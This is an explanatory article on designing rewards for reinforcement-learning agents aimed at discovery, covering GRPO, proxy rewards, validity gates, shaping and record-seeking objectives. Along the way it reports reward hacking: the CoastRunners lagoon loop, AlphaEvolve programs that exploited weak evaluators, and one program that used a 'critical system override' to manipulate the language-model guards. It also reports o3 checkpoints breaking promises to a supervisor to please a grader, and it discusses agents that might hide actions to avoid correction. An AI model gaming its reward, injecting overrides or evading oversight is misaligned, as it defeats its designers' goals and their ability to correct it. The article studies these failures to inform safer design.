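# Reward design for AI agents pursuing scientific, engineering and creative goals

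## What a reward is and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, for example by steering a vehicle, writing code or proposing an experiment. A reward function, which may be another program or a judge, gives a numerical score to what the agent did. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, which is much of the method's appeal for research, engineering and creative work, where often nobody could. But someone still has to define in numbers what counts as doing the task well, and this is called reward design.

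A simple reward can produce large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a language model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using a fixed layout that separated its reasoning from the answer. The reward did not specify how to reason. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and began to include checks on earlier steps.

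### Policy, return and discounting

The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. In a language model, the weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) determine the policy, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

An agent often takes many actions before anything good happens, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over time, the return:

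G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average return the agent gets by following it.

The discount factor, γ, can reverse what an agent learns to do. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or run an experiment that gives a reward of 10 after a hundred steps. With γ = 0.99, the experiment is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, so the agent should run it. With γ = 0.95, it is worth about 0.06, so the agent should take the immediate reward. Language model training often avoids this issue by giving one score at the end of an attempt and applying it equally to every token.

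### Learning from a group of attempts

A single score is hard to learn from. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the training procedure needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, about as large as the policy itself, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group-relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each attempt i gets an "advantage":

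Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one programming task, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If only one passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failures. To keep the change small, training limits how much credit one update can get for shifting a probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

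| Rewards of the four attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |

Subtracting the group mean gives a success three times as much weight when it is the only one as when two other attempts also succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours tasks on which the attempts mostly agree, and some researchers leave the division out. When every attempt fails, as in the bottom row, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Larger groups make that less likely. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in the 2024 work and 16 for R1.

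### The goal and its stand-in

Designers usually cannot compute how well an agent achieves the intended goal, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The standard example of how the two can differ is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing.

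OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that circled in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. The lagoon had three targets that reappeared some time after being knocked over, and the agent timed each pass to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. The agent's behavior was an example of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal.

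This general pattern is known in economics as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary policy. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the boat race, scoring points went along with racing until an agent was trained to maximise points. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives one reason why so many proxies have this weakness, which is that people write their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, as if the means were part of the goal. The targets along the route, for example, were useful only for leading a boat round the course, but the reward treated hitting them as a goal in itself.

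Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. CoastRunners is an example, with π as "finish the race" and π′ as "circle the lagoon".

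Their main result is that if the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that act partly at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: one that gives every policy the same value, which is useless, and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, an agent could toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policies those are, and both are rescaled so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. A fair coin then scores 0.5 on both. If some other policy scores 0.3 on the true reward and 0.7 on the proxy, switching to it from the fair coin raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which is a hack. To rule this out, each policy must score the same on the proxy as on the true reward, which means the proxy ranks every policy correctly. Restricting the agent to policies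 that do nearly as well as possible does not help.

When the list of policies is finite, a proxy can be useful and imperfect but still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the condition for this, which is that the list must be varied enough. If there are only two policies and one is better, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either correctly or backwards, so no useful proxy is both imperfect and unhackable. Neural networks vary continuously, so the earlier negative result is probably the better guide for them.

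Under the theorem's definition, a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even though training may never come near it. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could earn less reward for washing dishes by going off to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser and more practical definition, in which a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true one under some ordinary "base" policy. The danger is that optimisation pushes the agent's behaviour away from the behaviour in which the correlation held. This fits the boat example fairly well and suggests penalising the agent for moving far from the base policy. That penalty has an obvious drawback when the goal is to find something nobody has done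 before.

### Why discovery is a hard case

Success in research is rare and comes late. If a policy solves a task with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this formula to explain why models learn so little from hard problems. With 16 attempts per group, every attempt fails in 19% of groups when the chance of success is 10%, in 85% when it is 1%, and in 98% when it is 0.1%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the dead zone. Plain GRPO solved only about 35% of that study's hard problems when allowed 16 attempts at each. Those problems had reference solutions, and the chance of success on a question that no one has answered may be below 0.1%.

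Optimizing for average reward is also a problem when the goal is a discovery. Standard reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well on average, because people will use it repeatedly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as a solution whose reward exceeds that of the best one known, so a single success is enough. In the paper's example, the record for a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, is 2000 microseconds. Getting down to 1900 might take a breakthrough, yet a reward based on speed rises by only about 5%.

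The conflict is sharper across many attempts. For example, a kernel might score 2000 divided by its runtime in microseconds, or 0 if it fails. A cautious policy that matches the 2000-microsecond record in all 100 attempts averages 1.00. A reckless policy that fails 99 times and then reaches 1900 microseconds averages about 0.01. Ordinary training strongly favors the cautious policy, even though only the reckless one has discovered anything. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn of this collapse into safe actions. The average is still the right measure for some agents. A coding agent that serves thousands of customers should be judged on its usual work, so a designer has to know which situation applies.

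Novelty is also hard to reward, because a reward function has to specify in advance what earns a high score. A designer can do this for the kernel without knowing the solution, because a good kernel is correct and fast. A new scientific idea or a short story has no such ready definition, and a list of ideas worth rewarding could contain only ideas that someone has already had. An agent that searches widely enough to find solutions its designers never imagined will also find exploits they never imagined, such as the lagoon circuit, and a reward based only on surprise can't distinguish the two.

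### What gets rewarded and what gets learned

Training made the boat agent more likely to perform certain manoeuvres in certain places. The experiment doesn't establish that the agent wanted points, since a set of steering habits would explain its behaviour equally well.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly have been processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already present. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that cares about reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly care about other things.

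Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the question as more open. Several different motives could produce behaviour that earns the highest reward. An agent might pursue reward itself, have a long-term goal and seek reward in training as a means to it, or follow a collection of narrow habits that together produce the same behaviour. Training acts on behaviour, so it cannot select between motives that produce the same behaviour. A flawed reward, however, makes undesirable motives more likely. If some of a coding task's tests are mistaken, an agent that only tries to write correct code will score below one that also satisfies the mistaken tests.

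*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers used checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of a training run) of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They trained some copies further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

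This result is evidence against the strong form of Turner's view, since beliefs about the grader clearly came to drive behaviour, and more so as training went on. It is weaker evidence against the essay as written, because Turner allowed that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking, reward being the one thing all the tasks share. Højmark and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Their test does not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further end. In either case, an agent can learn to pursue that approval instead of the intended goal even when the reward function scores every training episode correctly.

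### Where the numbers come from

Tests are the most dependable source of reward where they exist. A program compares a final answer with the known one, compiles and runs code, or times a kernel. For work without a checkable answer, the reward has to come from a judge, which may be a person or a model trained to imitate people's preferences. For R1, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and learned judges for general helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The company kept learned judges away from the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Even for general tasks, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked the same outcome, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The remaining source is the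 agent's own learning. An intrinsic reward is given for novelty or improved predictions, so it needs neither a test nor a judge, and it can keep an agent exploring when all its other rewards are zero.

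## Choosing what to measure

A designer who wants a stronger alloy or a faster algorithm must first decide which observable result will count as success. The options differ in how much each check costs, how long it takes and how it can go wrong. The times below are rough.

| Evidence | Cost and delay | Main ways it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Cheap; seconds to minutes once the proof is in formal language | The formal statement differs from the question people meant |
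| Executed program with a score | Cheap; seconds to hours | Bugs, rounding errors, untested cases |
| Simulation | Moderate; minutes to days | The model omits something that matters in reality |
| Physical experiment | Expensive; hours to years | Noise, contamination, faulty equipment |
| Expert's judgement | Moderate to expensive; minutes to weeks | Experts miss errors and undervalue unfamiliar ideas |
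| Later uptake by a field | Little to collect; years | Fashion and prestige affect what people adopt |

Machine-checked proof is the measure least prone to error. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, credits this automatic checking with much of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Checking a formal proof is easy, but putting a proof into formal language can be hard. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to find new mathematical constructions. A second AI tool translated the proof for a three-dimensional construction into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for the tool,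 so the researchers checked it by hand.

Simulations let an agent test physical ideas quickly, but the reward is only as good as the simulation. *Generating Stable Materials with Large Language Model Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model trained with rewards based on a crystal's energy. The model learned to propose crystals with higher predicted stability, but such crystals may still be impossible to make. DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023, but Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, cite materials scientists who consider its output largely impossible to synthesise and of little use.

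Laboratory tests are closer to the goal, but few candidates get one. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, 211 went to a laboratory, and 17 of those met the target for binding. Biomedical tests are often slow, costly and only partly informative, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026).

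The filter's quality matters more when success is rare. Suppose one design in a thousand works, and a simulator approves all of the working designs but also 1% of the rest. From 100,000 designs, it would approve 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so over 90% of the approved designs would fail in the laboratory. An agent trained on the simulator's approval could do even worse, because training would steer it towards designs that the simulator wrongly approves.

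Experts can judge almost anything, including a plan that nobody has carried out. But according to 机器之心, Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, said on a podcast that reward models trained on people's preferences mostly capture style, intent and form and are not sensitive to correctness. Later uptake of the work takes years to observe, which is too long for a training run. Some developers have used conference acceptance instead, but it is a weak substitute. Thais and colleagues note that peer reviewers missed more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

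### The validity gate

Whatever the evidence, most results have to satisfy some rules before their quality matters. A fast program that gives wrong answers is worthless. The usual way to express this is to multiply:

R = V × S

S is the score, and V is the validity gate, which equals 1 if the result obeys every rule and 0 otherwise. If the reward were instead R = S + bV, where b is a bonus for validity, an invalid result with a high enough score could receive a higher reward than a valid one.

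In the GPU kernel example, the score is 2000 divided by the runtime in microseconds, so a correct kernel that matches the record scores 1. A fake kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros might finish in 20 microseconds and score 100. A bonus of 10 for correctness raises the correct kernel's score only to 11, so the fake still wins. With the gate, the fake scores 0 and the correct kernel still scores 1. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar rule, where only correct programs with high scores go back into the pool for further improvement.

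Multiplying the scores of invalid results by zero works only if valid results score above zero. If a kernel's score were minus its runtime, a broken kernel would score zero and rank above every correct one. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a problem about packing squares into a larger square by giving illegal packings a score of minus infinity and legal ones the sum of the squares' side lengths. Minus infinity works for AlphaEvolve because it only has to pick out the better programs. GRPO averages scores across a group, so it needs a finite penalty below the worst valid score.

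Addition can also work if the penalty is large enough. In another problem, the researchers wanted the largest set of whole numbers up to N in which every pair obeyed a certain rule. They scored a set by its size divided by N, minus 1 for each pair that broke the rule. Size divided by N can never exceed 1, so any set with a positive score must be valid.

This penalty scores a set with two bad pairs better than one with fifty, which gives the search a direction. A strict gate would treat both as equally worthless. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) recommends scoring invalid candidates by their distance from validity, and describes this as the part of the job that takes the most creativity and expertise.

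### How an evaluator defines the problem

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round. The language model's weights stay fixed, whereas TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the model on the problem. But AlphaEvolve's evaluator serves the same purpose as a reward function and can fail in the same ways.

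Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The researchers prompted the system for a method that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for those values and unreliable for others, because performance on other values did not affect the score.

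The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at a finite number of points, so the function could be negative between them. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, the researchers required the contacts to lie inside a fixed box, because solutions with nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise pass due to rounding errors.

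Their most striking example is a logic puzzle with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about a particular door. The program could ask two yes/no questions, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that in theory guarantee $110, but average winnings were only $83 because the models could not reliably follow the convoluted wording. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions tried to manipulate the guards instead. The best one announced a "critical system override" that required the guard to tell the truth. This removed the need to allow for lies, and it won $110 every time.

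A flawed measure can produce results that are easy to mistake for success. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

Writing the evaluator can therefore take most of the effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but their problems came from the mathematical literature, and most already had a number to improve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

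### Rewards from physical experiments

Some companies want to replace the evaluator with a laboratory. Periodic Labs, which Fedus founded with the materials researcher Ekin Dogus Cubuk, raised $300 million in 2025 and has built a laboratory in California. The company calls its approach a "physical reward function" in which "the ground truth is the experiment", according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. The company's main goal is a high-temperature superconductor. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* describes a similar plan at Radical AI, which has a US Air Force contract to develop alloys for hypersonic aircraft.

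FindTube's transcript of a company talk describes an agent, connected to a real laboratory, that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and earns a reward based on experimental data. Periodic's first model, Periodic Neon, released in September 2026, has the much more modest task of interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns, which carry information about how the atoms in a sample are arranged. Periodic trained Neon on data from its own laboratory, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. Any materials scientist needs to read instruments correctly, but that skill is still several steps away from finding a new material.

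Fedus argues for running a laboratory because published research is hard to learn from. Two groups may draw different conclusions from the same experiment, and papers leave out essential details and rarely report failures. The missing failures are a particular problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on comparing better attempts with worse ones.

Laboratories also produce misleading failures. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to repair them. If a robot jams and the reward function records the material as a failure, training will discourage what may have been a good idea. The attempt should be thrown out and repeated, not put through a validity gate, which would score it as zero.

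### Grounding rewards in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose extending this approach well beyond the laboratory. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained that way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it. An expert who rates the cake from its recipe alone is prejudging it. The term is loose, however, because their example of a grounded reward for designing a stronger material is tensile strength measured in a simulator, which may be wrong about the real material.

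Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level reward so that one agent can serve many goals. A neural network selects and combines signals to suit the user's request, so "improve my fitness" might become a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises that function, while feedback on the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts the network. Trial and error can then often correct a bad reward, though Silver and Sutton concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

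Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that no known reward function of this kind would give a powerful agent safe motives. The agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or an exam result by bribing the examiner. Making the user's feedback part of the reward gives the agent a reason to coerce the user. Byrnes argues that a cleverer way of choosing between combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous. Penalising bad behaviour directly has a related problem. Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a penalty for lying in practice punishes the agent for getting caught.

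Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. When the CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon, its designers can change the reward and train again. But an agent that is good enough at planning could foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that an agent attentive to human distress would change course before doing great damage, though he adds that an enormous amount of research remains. The agent's restraint would then depend on distress signals, which Byrnes argues it could also manipulate. A better reply is that an agent's motives need not come mainly from its reward. Byrnes is describing agents that learn nearly everything by reinforcement, and he accepts that current language models take most of their behaviour from human text. One commenter on the later essay argues that this text supplies the possible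 behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. The influence of human text is some comfort, but Højmark and colleagues found that o3's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on, so this protection may weaken with more reinforcement learning.

Another option is to build narrower agents. Byrnes grants that a short-term reward might reduce the incentive to seize resources or control people, but it would sacrifice the long-term planning that both sides want for general intelligence. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that proposes alloys for technicians to make and test. The objection is much stronger against a general assistant that pursues a user's goals for years. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function for such an agent probably exists but that nobody has found it.

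### Benchmarks and the aims of science

Even an accurate and safe measure can lead research in the wrong direction. A common complaint about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed score, is that improving the score on one yields only narrow improvements. Georgiev and colleagues found something similar with AlphaEvolve in 2025. It excelled at finding results that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, and they thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight. Selecting by a fixed score also discards stepping stones, which are results that score badly but lead to better ones.

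The complaint is less convincing against automatic checking in general. 机器之心 reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts across 17 fields, some with Lean proofs. A proof checker sets the standard of evidence, but it accepts any correct theorem, so it cannot be used to judge which theorems are worth proving.

Thais and colleagues, a group of scientists and philosophers, think that researchers have neglected this choice. They cite evidence that adopting AI narrows scientific fields towards problems on which AI makes measurable gains, and they complain that people promise to "accelerate" science without saying what its aims are. In their view, science should aim at human understanding. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, does not explain why proteins fold as they do. They think that even a system whose predictions were always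 correct would not be doing science.

They limit this argument to fundamental research, and a company that needs a working drug may reasonably settle for prediction. When the goal is understanding, they want AI systems to meet five standards: traceability, coherence, verifiability, calibration and intelligibility. Calibration is fairly easy to reward, because a program can compare an agent's stated probabilities with what happened. Intelligibility is much harder to reward, because it depends on whether a person can use the result to answer new questions. Measuring that would require tests on human readers, or a judge with a rubric.

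## Grading partial success and rewarding records

An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail and receive the same reward. Grading partial success is one way to avoid this. Suppose a programming task has five independent parts and the agent gets each part right 30% of the time. It completes all five in about one attempt in 400, so a group of 16 attempts contains no success 96% of the time. A graded reward, such as the share of parts completed, would differ between attempts in almost every group.

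Partial credit helps if progress on parts of a task leads towards completing all of it, which isn't always the case. A program that answers "no" to every question may pass half the tests without being any closer to correct. Partial credit can also change which policy is best. A policy that solves the whole task 10% of the time and otherwise completes nothing averages 0.1 with or without partial credit. A policy that reliably completes half the parts averages 0.5 with partial credit and 0 without it.

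A reward can also grade failures. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to improve programs for open mathematical problems. A response scored −0.4 if it contained no edit, −0.3 if the edit changed nothing, −0.2 if the new program crashed or produced no solution, and −0.1 if the solution broke the rules. Valid solutions scored zero or more. As with a validity gate, every invalid result ranks below every valid one, but a model that can't yet write working code can still raise its score by getting closer to a valid solution.

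The −0.3 penalty discourages returning a program unchanged, a problem specific to record-hunting. Most changes to a program already near the record make it worse, so leaving it alone is the safest way to earn a high score. ThetaEvolve also penalises any program that matches one already in its database, even if the comments differ.

### Bonuses for progress

Reward shaping keeps the final reward and adds smaller ones along the way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. If the bonus were 1 per metre, each lap of a circle 20 metres across would earn 20 on the half heading towards the goal and lose nothing on the other half.

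Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

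[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can make it zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

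For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then earn 20 on each lap as it approached the goal and lose 20 as it moved away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus that does not have this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy. A designer who knows the environment well may still find another kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged.

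The theorem guarantees that shaping does no lasting harm, but a badly chosen potential can slow learning. For language models trained with GRPO, shaping may have no effect. GRPO usually gives each attempt one total score, and the shaping bonuses add up to the same amount for every attempt from the same start, so subtracting the group mean removes them. The bonuses help only if training credits each step with its own bonus. ThetaEvolve and similar systems instead grade the finished result, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

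### The scale of the score

A designer who grades results also has to choose a scale. The table shows the extra reward a GPU kernel earns for each improvement in runtime (in microseconds) under five common scales.

| Reward | 8000 to 4000 | 4000 to 2000 | 2000 to 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: minus the runtime in milliseconds | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Inverse: 1000 / runtime | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic: log₂(8000 / runtime) | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
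| Ranked: place among these four, from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Capped: 2000 / runtime, at most 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so only their relative sizes matter. Each successive halving of the runtime raises the reward by a smaller amount with the raw score, a larger amount with the inverse score, and the same amount with the logarithm. A logarithm therefore suits quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. But with all three, the last step raises the reward by roughly a tenth as much as the step before it, or less, however hard the last step was.

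Ranking solves that problem by discarding the size of each improvement. A kernel twice as fast as its nearest rival earns no more reward than one that is slightly faster. This limits the damage from one extremely high score, but it also turns timing noise into differences in reward. Capping the reward limits the damage too, and suits an engineer who needs a part to be strong enough but has no use for extra strength. If the cap is set at the current record, though, an agent gets no extra reward for breaking it.

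ThetaEvolve combines several of these ideas. On one of its problems, useful scores lie between about 0.90 and 0.96, too narrow a range to separate good attempts from mediocre ones. Wang and colleagues rescale a chosen range to run from 0 to 1, clip scores outside it to the nearest end, and raise the result to a power. With a range of 0.90 to 0.96 and a power of 3, for example, a score of 0.94 becomes 0.30, 0.95 becomes 0.58 and 0.96 becomes 1. The upper limit has to be above the current record, or beating the record earns nothing extra.

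Records can also provide a scale for grading partial success. To compare progress on different problems, *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calculates what percentage of the gap between the starting score and the best known score a run closes.

### Rewarding the best attempt

Under all these scales, ordinary training still maximises an average, whereas a discovery needs only one solution s with R(s) > r_sota, the best known reward, and a wider margin makes it more significant. In TTT-Discover, Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replaced the average with an "entropic" objective:

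J = log E[exp(βR)]

E is the average over the attempts that the policy makes from a given starting solution, and β is a positive number. The exponential gives high rewards disproportionate weight. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) divides the same expression by β. The result approaches the average reward as β goes to zero and the maximum reward as β goes to infinity. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so if two policies have the same average reward, the objective favours the one whose rewards vary more.

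In the earlier example, the cautious policy always earns 1, so its J is β. The reckless policy earns 1.053 once in 100 attempts, so its J is about 1.053β − 4.6. The reckless policy has the higher J only if β is above about 88.

In training, the objective gives each attempt the advantage

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / (group mean of exp(βr)) − 1.

Suppose four kernels each score 1000 divided by their runtime. One fails, two match the 2000-microsecond record and one reaches 1900.

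| Attempt | Reward | GRPO | Entropic, β = 50 | Entropic, β = 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Matches the record | 0.5 | +0.54 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Matches the record | 0.5 | +0.54 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Beats the record | 0.526 | +0.66 | +1.60 | +2.09 |

GRPO reinforces matching the record almost as strongly as beating it. The entropic objective reinforces only the new record and makes the two matching attempts less likely. (The table uses the unrounded reward of 0.5263.) TTT-Discover's code compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts, which would raise the new record's advantage at β = 50 from 1.60 to 4.59. Like GRPO, it also penalises drift from the original model.

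### Adjusting β

No fixed β works for every problem. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value that suits one unit of measurement fails in another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that a large β makes early training unstable, while a small one makes the advantages vanish later, when improvements are tiny. In one of their problems, the reward is proportional to the reciprocal of a bound. Improving the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises that reciprocal by 0.0003. With β = 2, which earlier work recommended, the better solution would get only 0.07% more weight.

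TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of N attempts. Each attempt's share of the total weight is

qᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

and the program raises β until

Σᵢ qᵢ ln(N qᵢ) = ln 2.

The left-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares are from equal. It is 0 when they are equal and ln N when one attempt has all the weight. The target, ln 2, is its value when half the attempts divide the weight equally and the rest have none. For the four kernels, meeting this target gives β ≈ 73, as in the last column of the table.

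β rises to separate attempts that score nearly the same, and falls when one attempt is far ahead so that this attempt does not dominate the update. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the advantages. The method needs scores that vary, because no finite β reaches the target if half or more of the attempts tie for first place. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit TTT-Discover to continuous rewards and leave pass-or-fail problems to future work.

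### Starting from earlier solutions

One response from a language model can hold only so much progress, so TTT-Discover keeps an archive of up to about 1,000 solutions and asks the model to improve on one of them. It chooses the starting solution s with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · (R_max − R_min) · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

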